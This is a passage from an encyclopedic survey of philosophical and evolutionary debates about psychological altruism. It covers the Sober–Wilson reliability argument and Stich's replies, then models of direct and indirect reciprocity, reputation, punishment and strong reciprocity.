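If Dunn acts to end his own current pain, he helps only when his daughter's trouble makes him feel bad. Sober and Wilson think it very unlikely that this feeling would perfectly match his belief that she is in trouble. On some nights Dunn would know about the fever but feel little and not help, whereas Ames would still help.

Stich answers that fear has the same weakness. Animals could in principle have evolved an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. They evolved fear instead, even though that belief sometimes fails to produce it, and anger and disgust work in much the same way. Sober and Wilson count the imperfect link between belief and distress against distress-driven parenting, but they don't explain why parenting should differ from these other cases.

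The comparison with fear answers an objection to hedonism but does not support it. A frightened man may run because he wants to live, not because he wants to feel less afraid, with the fear making his desire to live more urgent. Ames may be as upset about the fever as Dunn is, but Dunn is a hedonist because he fetches the doctor to get rid of the feeling.

Distress also has to be strong enough to outweigh competing feelings. Sober and Wilson point out that a hedonist's pleasure in seeing his children do well must exceed his pleasure in chocolate ice cream, and they suggest that this "may require some tricky engineering". Stich replies that fear needs the same tuning, since a tiger on the path has to frighten you far more than the risk of stubbing your toe if you run. He credits Edouard Machery with the point that altruists need tuning too. Ames has other ultimate desires, such as for food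 and sleep, and his desire to help his daughter has to outweigh them on most nights when she is ill. Both designs therefore need a way to rank motives, and it isn't obvious that ranking feelings is harder than ranking desires.

Neither worry applies directly if Dunn acts to avoid future pain. He only needs to believe that he would feel bad if he didn't help his daughter, so he could help her for years without feeling any distress.

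### Two routes to the same act

Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both altruistic and hedonistic motives would help more reliably than one with only hedonistic motives. If one motive fails to make the parent help a child in need, the other may still succeed. Engineers build backup systems into machines like the space shuttle for the same reason.

Stich agrees that backups improve reliability but points out that they also have drawbacks. Engineered and evolved systems both have many vital parts without a backup. People have one heart and one liver, and the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after damage to a heat shield that had no spare. Sober and Wilson give no reason to think that the benefits of a second motive for parental care would outweigh its drawbacks.

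The comparison with organs makes this objection look stronger than it is. On Sober and Wilson's account, an extra desire uses machinery that the parent already has, so it should burden the parent much less than a second liver would. A more serious difficulty is that the two routes share most of their parts. Suppose that either motive alone gets a parent to help 95 times in 100. If the two fail independently, a parent with both will fail only once in 400 times. But if four of every five failures occur because the parent didn't notice that the child was ill, a parent with both motives will still fail about four times in 100. Sober and Wilson require only that the routes operate "at least somewhat independently", and the size of the benefit depends on how independent they are.

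### When helping brings no relief

Their best argument is that an instrumental desire weakens when acting on it doesn't bring what the person wanted. If Dunn sits up all night with a screaming baby only to make himself feel better, and he feels worse in the morning, he should be less inclined to do it again. He would keep the desire only if he were, in their phrase, "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

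Stich thinks they move too fast. After a bad night, Dunn might conclude that he had tried the wrong remedy and still believe that helping brings relief. But Stich accepts the underlying point, and calls the argument powerful and original. Both kinds of hedonist depend on a linking belief about how helping affects their feelings. Evidence, sound or misleading, could undermine that belief, and so could a theory Dunn picked up from a friend. Losing the belief would also do more damage than occasionally failing to feel distress, because a father who sometimes feels no distress still looks after his child most of the time, while a hedonist without the linking belief stops doing so altogether, except by accident.

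The danger is greater for a Dunn who acts to end current pain, because every time he helps, by fetching the doctor for example, he tests his belief by finding out whether he feels better. A Dunn who acts to avoid future pain believes "if I don't help, I will feel bad", which he can test directly only by not helping, and as long as he believes it he will mostly help. He could still find out by accident, for instance if he returned from a long voyage, learned that his daughter had been ill, and found that he didn't much mind. Sober and Wilson's argument is therefore considerably stronger against the hedonist who acts to end current pain, though they say it would be the same for either kind.

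### A belief that evidence cannot revise

Stich then considers the possibility that Sober and Wilson raise but dismiss. Philosophers usually think that a belief can be revised in light of almost any other belief. Someone who believes that a café is open will stop believing it when they see that its door is locked. But cognitive scientists also describe belief-like states that are used in reasoning but hardly change in response to evidence and usually can't be introspected. Stich calls them sub-doxastic states, meaning roughly "below belief".

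Stich's main example is grammar. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, people speak by following internal rules that they cannot state. A speaker can hold a completely mistaken theory of his own language and go on speaking exactly as before. Stich's other example is the "core beliefs" about how physical objects behave that the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke attribute to infants. Adults learn better physics, but in some experiments the old assumptions still affect what they do.

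If Dunn's linking belief were a state of this kind, a sleepless night could not change it. He would always want to do what helped his daughter most, and so would be as reliable as Ames. Yet on the natural reading the desire would still be instrumental, because he would have it only as a means to his own comfort. Stich argues that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out this possibility, not that parents actually work this way. He adds that fixed representations have often evolved to protect important behaviour from the systems that revise beliefs.

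Garson replies that this narrows the gap in reliability without closing it. The revised Dunn needs an ultimate desire for comfort, a fixed linking state and an instrumental desire to help, while Ames needs only one desire. A mutation might, for example, prevent the linking state from developing. Garson adds that even very small differences in fitness can matter over long periods.

If one design left 0.1% more descendants per generation than the other, its share of the population would rise from 1% to 99% in about 9,200 generations, or roughly 230,000 years. But chance overwhelms much smaller differences. In a breeding population of 10,000, selection becomes ineffective when the difference falls to around one part in 20,000. Mutation disables any given gene perhaps once in 100,000 copies. A linking state that relied on a single extra gene would therefore reduce its bearers' reproduction too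 little for selection to remove it. If it relied on a hundred extra genes, the reduction would be about 0.1% and selection could act. Garson's reply is sound in principle, but whether it works depends on facts about the brain that nobody knows.

In his 2016 paper, Stich argued that an instrumental desire can outlive the belief behind it and become ultimate, as Emma's desire to keep her community's norms did. If parents are like Emma, Sober and Wilson were wrong that Dunn's desire to help would fade with his linking belief. But the surviving desire would be terminal concern for his daughter, so he would have become an altruist. If the desire did fade, he would be an unreliable parent. Dunn can therefore remain both a reliable parent and a hedonist only if his linking belief is fixed.

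### From reliability to efficiency

The philosopher Armin Schulz at first defended Sober and Wilson's argument. In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011), he maintained that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to establish Stich's conclusion. But in a 2013 conference paper, *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, he conceded that an egoist with a suitably "sticky" belief would help just as reliably as an altruist, and said the debate about reliability had reached an impasse.

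Schulz addresses the problem by asking what beliefs and desires are for. Reflexes are quick and need little processing, but an animal that relies on them needs a separate response for each situation. Beliefs and desires simplify complicated decisions, because one desire can guide behaviour in many situations when it combines with changing information. A sticky belief fits badly into such a system. Dunn would have to reason from his comfort to his daughter's needs every time, although the conclusion could never change. It would be simpler to want her needs met for their own sake, as Ames does, or to help by reflex. Schulz therefore expects sticky egoism to be a temporary stage in evolution that gives way to either altruistic desires or reflexes.

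Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, developed this into an argument about cognitive efficiency. Non-egoists can often work out how to help faster and with less attention than helpers who must first consider what they would gain, so selection often favours moving away from pure egoism. But Schulz says the same pressure can also produce helpers who are neither altruists nor egoists, including some who help by reflex and others he calls "reciprocation-focused behaviorist helpers".

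The efficiency argument avoids the stalemate over sticky beliefs, because it treats the extra step itself as a disadvantage. The gain in efficiency may be small, though. Dunn doesn't have to work out from scratch each evening that he wants his daughter to be well. He could have reached that conclusion years ago and stored it, as most people do with their reasons for going to work. If he then forgot the reason, he would be in Emma's position. If a fixed state went on sustaining the conclusion in the background, he might decide nearly as quickly as Ames. Schulz's argument is strongest against an egoist who keeps consulting his own interests, which few egoists need to do when caring for their own children.

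Reflexes would also serve human parents poorly, because a sick child may need water, warmth, a doctor or simply to be left to sleep, and the parent has to work out which. Sober and Wilson's premise that human parenting depends heavily on desires is therefore plausible. If Schulz is right that wanting the child's welfare directly is more efficient than wanting it as a means to the parent's own pleasure, then altruism is the more likely result in our species.

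### Can hedonism explain everything?

In the same book, Sober and Wilson argue that neither psychological experiments nor philosophical arguments have refuted hedonism, since hedonists keep finding another explanation. Gilbert Harman noticed that the stronger this argument is, the weaker their evolutionary argument against hedonism becomes. To show that hedonists can always find an explanation, Sober and Wilson would need a general method for turning any account of someone's motives into a hedonistic one. Applied to Ames, that method would produce a hedonist who behaves the same way, so selection would not favour Ames over the hedonist.

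They could answer that a recipe for matching behaviour need not match reliability. A hedonist explanation can fit everything Ames has done so far and still describe a more fragile mind, which would fail more often over thousands of generations. This answer works against most hedonist explanations, but poorly against the sticky linking state, which Stich introduced to remove the fragility.

Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, argues that the reliability argument and the experiments on altruism rest on the same everyday patterns of inference about motives, so Sober and Wilson are confused when they trust the argument and reject the experiments. One such pattern is that people who do something only as a means to an end stop once they learn that it doesn't work. In the reliability argument, Sober and Wilson use this pattern to predict what a hedonistic parent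 would do, and an experimenter can use it to interpret what a volunteer did. Anyone who accepts the first use should accept the second, though a particular experiment may have other faults.

John Lemos thought the evolutionary argument too weak in its existing form and preferred an older one by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and expected most of them to refuse a lifetime inside it. A mother would presumably refuse a lifelong illusion that her children were thriving while the real ones went hungry, which is hard to explain if she wants only pleasant experiences. A hedonist can answer that the thought of abandoning her children is so unpleasant that she turns the machine down to be rid of it. Lemos defended Nozick's argument against replies from Sober and Wilson, among others. It has at least one advantage over the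 evolutionary argument, because it relies on what parents want now and not on assumptions about which mutations occurred.

### What the argument rules out

Sober and Wilson chose the hardest opponent, but their argument works better against easier ones. Burke, who gives fish because he expects help in return, might also have a child. If he fed his son only because he wanted support in old age, he would have a reason to stop whenever he came to believe that either of them would die young. He could come to believe this much more easily than he could stop believing that neglecting his child would feel terrible, and in a society where many children died, he would often have been reasonable to believe it. Selection would have strongly disfavoured parents whose care depended on such beliefs. In theory, Burke would keep feeding his son if he had a fixed belief that he would be supported in old age,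 but he would have to hold that belief even while the child was dying.

The evolutionary argument therefore makes it very likely that parental care doesn't depend on what the child can do for the parent later. It also makes terminal concern more likely than hedonism, but how much more likely depends on how evolution would have built the linking belief. This is less than Sober and Wilson hoped for, but the first conclusion is the one that matters most when the recipient of care is powerless, since neither Ames nor Dunn needs his daughter to be able to reward or punish him.

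However, selection can favour giving up on a sickly infant for the sake of later children, so reliable care for each child cannot be the only thing it favours.

### When circumstances change

A fixed linking state might not make Dunn and Ames act alike. Stich argues that such a state would keep the desire to help reliably present but would not ensure that this desire outweighed others. Dunn's wish for comfort, combined with ordinary beliefs, could also lead to other plans.

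The answer depends on what the fixed state represents. If it is a belief that helping his daughter will end his own distress, Dunn can also believe, correctly, that the distress will end if he walks out of earshot. He could then leave her crying even though no evidence could shake his belief that helping works. Parents have always been able to walk away, so selection would have disfavoured this design for as long as it existed, even with an unrevisable belief.

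"If I don't do what helps her most, I will feel bad" is a better belief for the purpose, because it gives Dunn a reason not to walk away. It might still fail in a new situation. If a doctor offered Dunn a pill that abolishes guilt, Dunn would have a fixed belief that he would feel bad if he didn't help and an ordinary belief that the pill would prevent this. What he did would depend on which belief guided his reasoning, and selection could not have settled that in advance, because no ancestor had ever encountered such a pill.

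Schulz describes a stronger state, the belief that helping others is the best way to maximise one's own pleasure. A parent who could never doubt this would think nothing else could bring him more pleasure, so he would refuse the pill and Nozick's machine. He would also have to keep believing it if his daughter were trapped in a burning house and he could save her only by dying. The belief would be absurd there, because he would enjoy nothing once dead, yet some parents do go in. The difference between such a man and Ames would show only if something damaged the belief itself, as a stroke might. His desire to help would still be instrumental by the usual definition, but his daughter could infer almost nothing from that about how he would treat her.

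Terminal concern can be fragile too, in a way the reliability argument doesn't address. Garson distinguishes the usual hedonism, a view about what people ultimately want, from what he calls reinforcement hedonism, a view about why their ultimate desires last. On the second view, Ames does want his daughter to be well for her own sake, but he would soon stop wanting it if the desire were no longer associated with pleasure.

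Garson draws support from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who thinks that pleasure and pain keep an animal's goals in line with its bodily needs. In one of Dickinson's experiments, researchers made a rat sick some hours after it drank sugar water. The rat went for the sugar water again at the next opportunity, and it lost the desire only when it tasted the drink and immediately felt ill. The rat had wanted sugar water, and nausea changed what it wanted without ever being part of its goal.

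Sober and Wilson cannot extend their argument to this view. They could treat altruism and hedonism as needing equal resources because the two differ only in the content of a desire. Ways of maintaining desires differ in their machinery, and nobody knows which needs fewer resources or is more reliable. Garson allows that just imagining a desire fulfilled can be pleasant enough to sustain it, so a father could go on wanting the best for a daughter who hadn't spoken to him in years. This makes the view hard to test through behaviour. Garson says it would count against the view if pleasure and the strengthening of desires turned out to be separate effects of a common cause, such as dopamine signals in the brain.

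### From children to strangers

Parental care is the easiest kind of caring to explain. In *Review of Unto Others*, Blackmore regrets that Sober and Wilson made it their main example, because it is the "least peculiar kind of human caring". But Garson notes that they wanted to show that group selection could produce psychological altruism towards fellow group members as well as offspring.

The argument for parents depends on more reliable help being better for the helper's genes. That is nearly always true when parents help their own healthy infant. Helping strangers only sometimes benefits the helper's genes, so a desire to help them that no evidence can weaken is a liability.

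Let helping bring the helper a gain g, in offspring, in a share q of encounters, and a loss l in the rest. A helper with an unshakeable desire gets qg − (1 − q)l on average. A helper who responds to evidence avoids the bad encounters but mistakenly withholds help in a share f of the good ones, and so gets (1 − f)qg. The unshakeable desire does better when

f > (1 − q)l / qg.

If q = 0.95, g = 20 and l = 1 for an infant, the unshakeable desire is better when the other parent makes mistakes more than about 0.3% of the time. If q = 0.5 and g = l for a stranger, the threshold is 100%, so the unshakeable desire can never do better. Reliability is most valuable when neglect is disastrous and help is rarely wasted. These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on them.

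This counts against helping everyone regardless of how they behave. It is compatible with terminal concern like the soldier's, which ends when a comrade betrays him. But the reliability argument no longer favors altruism in dealings with strangers, because it treated sensitivity to evidence as a weakness of instrumental concern, and terminal concern for strangers would now need to be sensitive to evidence too.

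The argument is also harder to extend to groups, because subversion from within applies to motives too. Selection between groups favours the motive that more reliably produces help, but selection within a group favours the less reliable one. Care for a healthy only child involves no such conflict, because a parent who fails the child lowers their own fitness.

Concern for strangers might owe more to culture than to genes. In his 2016 paper, Stich assumes for the sake of argument that Daniel Batson's experiments show that some people are psychological altruists. Nearly all of Batson's participants were American college students. Americans often differ from most other people in psychological studies, and students often differ from other Americans. So altruism could be like skill at throwing an American football, which is common in some cultures and rare in others. Any explanation of it would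 then have to include local history.

Stich suggests that the machinery for internalising norms could lead people in different communities to want to help different people. Sripada thinks this machinery evolved because communities can get along equally well with different norms, as long as their members follow the same ones. People raised in a community whose norms require helping travellers would grow up wanting to help them, while people raised without that norm might not. Stich adds that some concern, including concern for one's own children, could still be hardwired and have a purely evolutionary explanation.

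He counts the desires that such norms produce as altruistic. This seems hasty, because wanting to follow the norm is not the same as wanting the traveller to be safe and fed. The two desires lead to different actions when the prescribed help is useless. For example, if the norm requires a host to offer wine to a guest whom wine makes ill, a host who only wanted to follow the norm would still pour it.

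Stich wants researchers to study helping norms in many more cultures, and to run versions of Batson's experiments there, to settle how much of human altruism is specific to particular cultures. We can't yet tell from the evidence whether concern for strangers is a general human trait, and Schulz's efficiency argument doesn't require that it is. A fisherman whose neighbours usually return favours could learn to help them through repeated reward, without wanting them to be better off or calculating what he will get back. He would decide as quickly as an altruist, but would probably stop helping some time after the favours stopped.

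## Reciprocity, reputation and punishment

Two unrelated fishermen can both feed their families better over a season if each shares his catch when he has had a good day and the other has caught nothing. A basket of fish is worth more to a hungry household than to a full one, so b exceeds c each time. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that selection can favour such exchanges between unrelated animals. Like Haldane, he imagined a drowning man. If nobody jumps in, the man dies half the time. If somebody does, both drown one time in 20. A rescuer who never needs rescuing has only taken a risk. But if the two men's positions are later reversed and the other jumps in, each has swapped a one-in-two chance of drowning for about a one-in-ten chance.

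Trivers called the exchange of help over time reciprocal altruism. A helper who gets back more than he gave has not lowered his lifetime fitness, so his help is not evolutionary altruism, and many theorists now call the exchange direct reciprocity. Its weakness is that a man rescued from drowning does better still if he never risks rescuing anyone himself.

### The chance of meeting again

Whether cheating pays depends on how likely the two are to deal with each other again. Suppose that they repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, with b and c as before, and that after every round there is a chance w that they play another. Your partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever you did in the previous one. If you defect once, you save c. With probability w there is a next round, in which your partner withholds b. If you cooperate in that round, the two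 of you are then back where you started. So cooperating pays when

wb > c, or w > c/b.

Permanent defection gives the same threshold. A permanent defector gets b once and nothing afterwards, while a cooperator gets b − c per round for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed 1/3 for cooperation to do better.

| Chance of another round (w) | Expected rounds | Total from cooperating | Total from always defecting |
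|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

The condition for reciprocity looks like Hamilton's rule with relatedness, r, replaced by w, the probability that the partner will be around to respond. Reciprocity therefore doesn't favor paying a brother's debts if he will never learn who paid them, though kin selection can.

The condition applies only where tit-for-tat is already common. To get started among defectors, reciprocity needs some assortment, meaning that tit-for-tat players meet one another more often than they would by chance. A single tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each defector it meets. If a few arrive together and w is 9/10, each earns 20 from a game with another newcomer, so they do better than the defectors once about one in 20 of their games is with one another.

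The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous around 1980. He invited game theorists to send in programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played them all against one another. Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, was among the shortest of the 14 entries and won. Axelrod published the results and asked for new entries. He received 62, and tit-for-tat won again. It never outscores the opponent it is playing, but it did well on average because it got many opponents to cooperate.

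Tit-for-tat's success also depended partly on the strategies it faced. Zefferman (2013) recounts in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation* that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but did not win the second.

Some animals seem to help those that have helped them. Flycatchers take a risk when they attack an owl to drive it away from their neighbours' nest. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment from 2008 in which 32 pairs of flycatchers could help either a pair that had helped them before or a pair that had not. Thirty attacked the owl near the pair that had helped them, two stayed at their nests, and none went to the pair that had not helped.

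### A known last round

If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither can lose anything later by defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then change the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well. By the same reasoning, they defect in every earlier round.

Few people reason that far back. In laboratory games of fixed length, players commonly cooperate for a while and stop near the end. A player who suspects that his partner won't reason all the way back has a reason to cooperate until near the end. But in the last round, a player who cares only about material payoffs has little reason to cooperate. Outside the laboratory, the last round can come when someone emigrates or becomes terminally ill, or when one party becomes too strong for the other to punish.

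### The folk theorem

When players don't know which round of a game will be the last, cooperation is one of very many possible outcomes. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s and 1960s, and they call it the folk theorem because nobody knows who first proved it.

A player who always defects in the b-and-c game never scores below 0, whatever the other player does. According to the theorem, if w is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can produce any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives both players more than each can guarantee alone. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy while the other keeps to his.

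Suppose, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before, that Burke helps Cole every day while Cole helps Burke every other day. Cole averages 2.5 a day and Burke 0.5. Each will stop helping for good if the other departs from this pattern. Burke resents the arrangement but does worse by breaking it, as long as the chance of another day is at least about 77%. If both helped every day, each would average 2, and that pattern is also an equilibrium. A pattern in which neither ever helps is an equilibrium too.

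Repeated dealings can therefore sustain fairness or exploitation, depending on a society's history. Selection does not reliably favor the cooperative outcome either. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed how tit-for-tat can be displaced. Suppose a few players adopt suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. When it meets ordinary tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting for the rest of the game. When it meets tit-for-two-tats, which overlooks a single defection, they cooperate from the second round on. Tit-for-two-tats therefore does better than tit-for-tat and spreads. But the suspicious players do better still, because they can defect once against each tit-for-two-tats partner without retaliation, and they eventually take over and defect against one another in every round.

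### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a subtler way to exploit a partner. They studied players who remember only the previous round and cooperate with some probability, and showed that one such player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an extortioner could follow these rules:

- After both cooperated, cooperate 80% of the time.
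- After cooperating while the partner defected, cooperate 30% of the time.
- After defecting while the partner cooperated, cooperate 50% of the time.
- After both defected, defect.

If the game goes on long enough, the extortioner's average score will be exactly twice the partner's. If the partner always defects, both get 0, and if the partner always cooperates, he gets about 1.14 and the extortioner gets about 2.29. Since 1.14 is the most the partner can get, a partner who cares only about his own score should cooperate every time and accept the unequal split.

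Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a ratio of one to one. Extortion is less effective across a whole population than against one victim, because two extortioners who meet end up with nothing. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin reported in 2013 that generous relatives of these strategies, which accept a smaller share of the gains than their partners, do better than extortioners in large populations. In an experiment that Christian Hilbe and colleagues published in 2014, extortionate computer programs outscored the individual humans they played but earned less than generous programs did, because the humans refused to cooperate fully with them. Under the rules above, a victim who refuses loses half as much as the extortioner does. In a game he cannot otherwise change, a victim would refuse only if he cared about something besides his own score, such as fairness.

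### Reputation

Most people in a large village rarely deal with any particular neighbour, so w is small, but they may still hear how he treated others. Indirect reciprocity means helping people who have helped third parties. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund developed the theory of it from 1998 onwards.

Suppose that everyone meets a long series of strangers, half the time as someone who can help and half the time as someone who needs it, and never meets the same person twice. They help everyone except those they know to have refused others. The chance that a person knows a stranger's record is q. For each pair of meetings, a helper pays c and receives b, while someone who never helps receives b only from those who don't know his record. Helping does better when

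b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to qb > c, or q > c/b.

If helping gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, helpers do better than misers only when the probability q of knowing a stranger's record is above 1/3. At q = 1/2, a helper gets 2 and a miser gets 1.5. At q = 1/4, a helper still gets 2, but a miser gets 2.25.

Both conditions describe enforcement. They compare what a player saves by defecting with the loss that others can then impose, multiplied by the chance that they will be able to impose it.

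The derivation assumes that people can refuse a miser without becoming known as misers themselves. Nowak and Sigmund's first version, image scoring, did not allow for this. Each person's score rose when he helped and fell when he refused, whoever was asking. If Burke turned away a notorious miser, the next stranger would see only that Burke had refused somebody. In 1986, Robert Sugden had described a more discriminating rule, called standing, under which a person loses good standing only by refusing someone who is in good standing.

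In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa modelled people whose reputations were either good or bad, and combined every way of judging an act with every way of deciding whether to help. Of the 4,096 combinations, only eight kept cooperation high and resisted invasion. These became known as the "leading eight".

| What a person does | Image scoring | Standing | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone good | Score rises | Good | Good |
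| Refuses someone good | Score falls | Bad | Bad |
| Is good and refuses someone bad | Score falls | Stays good | Stays good |
| Is good and helps someone bad | Score rises | Stays good | Good under four, bad under the other four |

All eight also let a bad person regain a good reputation by helping someone good, but they depend on everyone agreeing who is good. In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues simulated people with private, sometimes mistaken opinions, and disagreements multiplied. One person's justified refusal looked to another like meanness, and most of the eight no longer sustained much cooperation.

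Reputation has large effects outside the laboratory. Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman, David Rand and Martin Nowak worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners when the grid was close to a blackout. Preventing a blackout benefits everyone, including people who don't sign up. The researchers put sign-up sheets near residents' shared mailboxes, some asking for a name and flat number and others only for a code that neighbours could not decipher. In their study of 2,413 people, published in 2013, participation was three times as high when neighbours could see who had signed up. This was more than four times the effect of the $25 payment the company had previously offered.

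These residents may have cared about both blackouts and their neighbours' opinions, but most of the extra volunteers came forward because others would see them do it. If natural selection favoured helping because it improves reputation, people need only be disposed to help when others will learn of it. How often people give when nobody can find out is a separate experimental question.

### Punishment as a public good

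Someone who refuses to help a miser keeps the c that helping would have used up. But when several people pay into a common fund, withholding help from someone who doesn't pay also withholds it from those who do. The group can deal with him only by punishing him directly, which takes the punisher's time or goods, or puts the punisher in danger.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this with students in Zurich. According to *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009), four players each received 20 units and could put any number of them into a shared project. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back 0.4 for each unit he put in. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32. If three gave everything and the fourth nothing, the three ended with 24 and the free-rider with 44. In some rounds,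 players then saw what the others had given and could pay to punish them. In the later of two experiments, each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

Suppose one of the three contributors spends 5 units to punish the free-rider. The free-rider loses 15, which is more than the 12 he gained by keeping his money, so he may well contribute next time. But the punisher now has 19 units, while the other two contributors still have 24 and will benefit just as much if the free-rider reforms. Punishing is therefore itself a cooperative act that everyone would like somebody else to perform, and economists call contributors who don't pay for it second-order free-riders.

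If the same four people play together repeatedly, a selfish player might punish others because he will share in their later contributions. Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment removed that motive by never putting any two of its 240 students in the same group twice, so only strangers could benefit from any improvement in behaviour. Even so, about 84% of the students punished someone at least once in six rounds, and roughly three quarters of the punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones. About three quarters of students gave at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while about three quarters gave 5 or fewer in the last round without it.

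### Strong reciprocity

Fehr, Gintis and others took such results as evidence for what they called strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate with cooperators and to punish defectors at a personal loss, even with no prospect of a later benefit. Gintis argued in 2000 that ordinary reciprocity fails when a group needs it most. If war or famine threatens to scatter a band, its members are less likely to meet again (w falls), and people who cooperated for the sake of future benefits stop, but a band that includes some strong reciprocators might survive.

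Boyd, Gintis and colleagues explained in 2003 why punishing might evolve through group competition more easily than contributing does. A contributor loses c however many others contribute, but a punisher loses something only when there is somebody to punish. Once nearly everyone cooperates, punishers do almost as well as those who leave punishment to others, so selection within the group works against them only weakly. Even modest competition between groups can then outweigh that selection.

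Critics think the experiments have a simpler explanation. Qirko, in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, describes a large group of researchers who hold that kinship, reciprocity and costly signalling (showing off wealth or skill through generosity) can account for all human cooperation. They think that when people cooperate with no prospect of return, an evolved disposition is misfiring in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, a student who punishes a stranger in a laboratory experiment may feel what his ancestors felt towards a cheat they would meet again.

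The term "altruistic punishment" also suggests a kinder motive than the evidence supports. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities and found that in some of them people often punished those who had given more than they had. Hetzer and Sornette simulated agents with a fixed dislike of a particular kind of unfairness and a readiness to punish that could evolve. Agents that minded only when they had contributed at least as much as others but earned no more evolved to spend about 0.2 units for each unit by which another's contribution fell short of their own, which matches the Zurich data. At that rate, someone who gave 20 spends 4 to punish someone who gave nothing, and this removes exactly the 12 that the non-contributor gained. These agents don't care about anyone else's welfare, so the simulation shows that a dislike of being worse off is enough to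 produce the punishment. It doesn't show that selection produces the dislike, because the modellers built that in.

Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, combine three kinds of conduct in one strategy. Its followers help their next partner, whoever that is, after someone has helped them. Otherwise they help partners with a good reputation and give up some of their own payoff to punish those with a bad one. Other animals also pass on help they have received. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, trained female rats to pull a stick that delivered food to another rat, and found that they pulled more often for an unfamiliar partner if another rat had just helped them.

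In Sasaki and Uchida's model, people keep a good reputation only if they do all three things. Unconditional helpers therefore get a bad reputation when they help defectors, and the strategy's followers punish them too. This solves the second-order problem, but only while there are defectors to help. Without defectors, unconditional helpers look just like the strategy's followers, so their numbers can drift upwards, and defectors can then exploit them. The population settles into a mixture of followers and defectors, in which the defectors protect the strategy by exposing those who won't enforce it. If too few people follow the strategy at the start, everyone ends up defecting.

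Without punishment, followers make up (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the stable mixture, which is half when b = 3 and c = 1. Punishment raises that share. It also raises average payoffs if b is large enough relative to c and punishers lose little enough relative to the harm they inflict. Otherwise, the losses from fines and the effort of imposing them outweigh the gain from extra cooperation. The mixture can also survive when keeping track of reputations slightly lowers payoffs, whereas a strategy that only rewards good reputations and punishes bad ones cannot. Sasaki and Uchida assume that reputations are public and free of errors, but disagreement about reputations undermined most of the leading eight.

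### Gratitude, guilt and friendship

None of these conditions requires caring, and Burke can act on them as well as anyone. But Trivers thought people were more complicated than Burke. He proposed that selection through reciprocity had given them several emotions that regulate exchange. Liking a person starts partnerships by making it rewarding to help him. Gratitude makes the recipient want to repay help, especially when it was a sacrifice for the giver and valuable to the recipient. Anger stops a generous person from continuing to help someone who takes advantage. Guilt makes a cheat who has been caught, or is likely to be, offer amends before he loses a valuable partner. Trivers also expected people to fake all of these feelings, and to become good at noticing when others did.

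Later research on gratitude is consistent with this. According to *Benefit valuation predicts gratitude* (Forster, Pedersen et al., 2017), people feel grateful when an act reveals that the other person values them, especially when the benefit is larger than they expected. Help given only for pay doesn't reveal this. A person who visibly cares about others could therefore attract better partners, provided others can read motives.

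The friendship Trivers describes could be terminal concern like the soldier's, which ends if a comrade betrays him but not if a comrade is crippled. Tit-for-tat likewise depends on what a partner has done, whereas wb > c depends on what he may still do. Selection would therefore favour a disposition to care less about a friend who was loyal but unlikely to help in future, as well as one who betrayed us, if such a disposition were available and made few mistakes.

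John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described the banker's paradox in 1996. Banks prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, and when people help only those who are likely to repay them, those who most need help are likewise the worst investments. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that our ancestors escaped this problem partly by becoming irreplaceable to a few others. If your singing or your knowledge of the reefs benefits me whatever you intend, I lose something when you die, so I gain by nursing you even if you never repay me. Selection could then favour deep attachment to particular people without any threat of retaliation, though the attachment would still depend on their being useful, or at least on cues that used to go with usefulness.

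### Generosity to people one will not meet again

People also help strangers who can do nothing for them. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a tourist who tips a waiter in a country she never plans to visit again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argued in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that reciprocity alone can produce such behaviour, because nobody can be certain that a meeting will be the last. Defecting on someone who would have been a partner for years forfeits all the gains of that partnership, which can be much larger than the c wasted by cooperating with someone you never see again.

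They simulated populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations. In each generation the agents formed random pairs, and each pair played either a single round or a repeated game. Agents didn't know which, but each saw a number about its partner that tended to be higher in repeated games. The ranges overlapped, so the number could mislead. Agents then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring. The researchers varied how common single rounds were, how long repeated games lasted, how large b was (c was always 1) and how informative the number was. They ran each of the 750 combinations four times.

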